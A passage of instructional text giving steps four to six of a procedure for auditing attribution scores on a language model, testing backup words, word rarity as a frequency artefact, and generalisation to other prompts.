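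4. **Change the possible backups too.** If single swaps have no effect, also replace the other words that support the same answer. Compare the result with replacing only those other words. If changing the rare word as well makes a clear difference, the model uses it as a backup, and the score may be right.
5. **Change the rarity.** Put in commoner words of the same kind and recompute the scores. If the answer moves, the model may be responding to rarity itself. If the score falls steadily while the answer holds, and differences in the number of tokens don't explain the fall, the auditor can call that part of the score a frequency artefact. If the score stays high, its cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the word's position.
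6. **Repeat the test on other prompts.** If irrelevant rare words show the same pattern there, the auditor can attribute a general bias to the method on this model, and tests with random weights can help to locate its source. Otherwise, the finding applies only to the original prompt.
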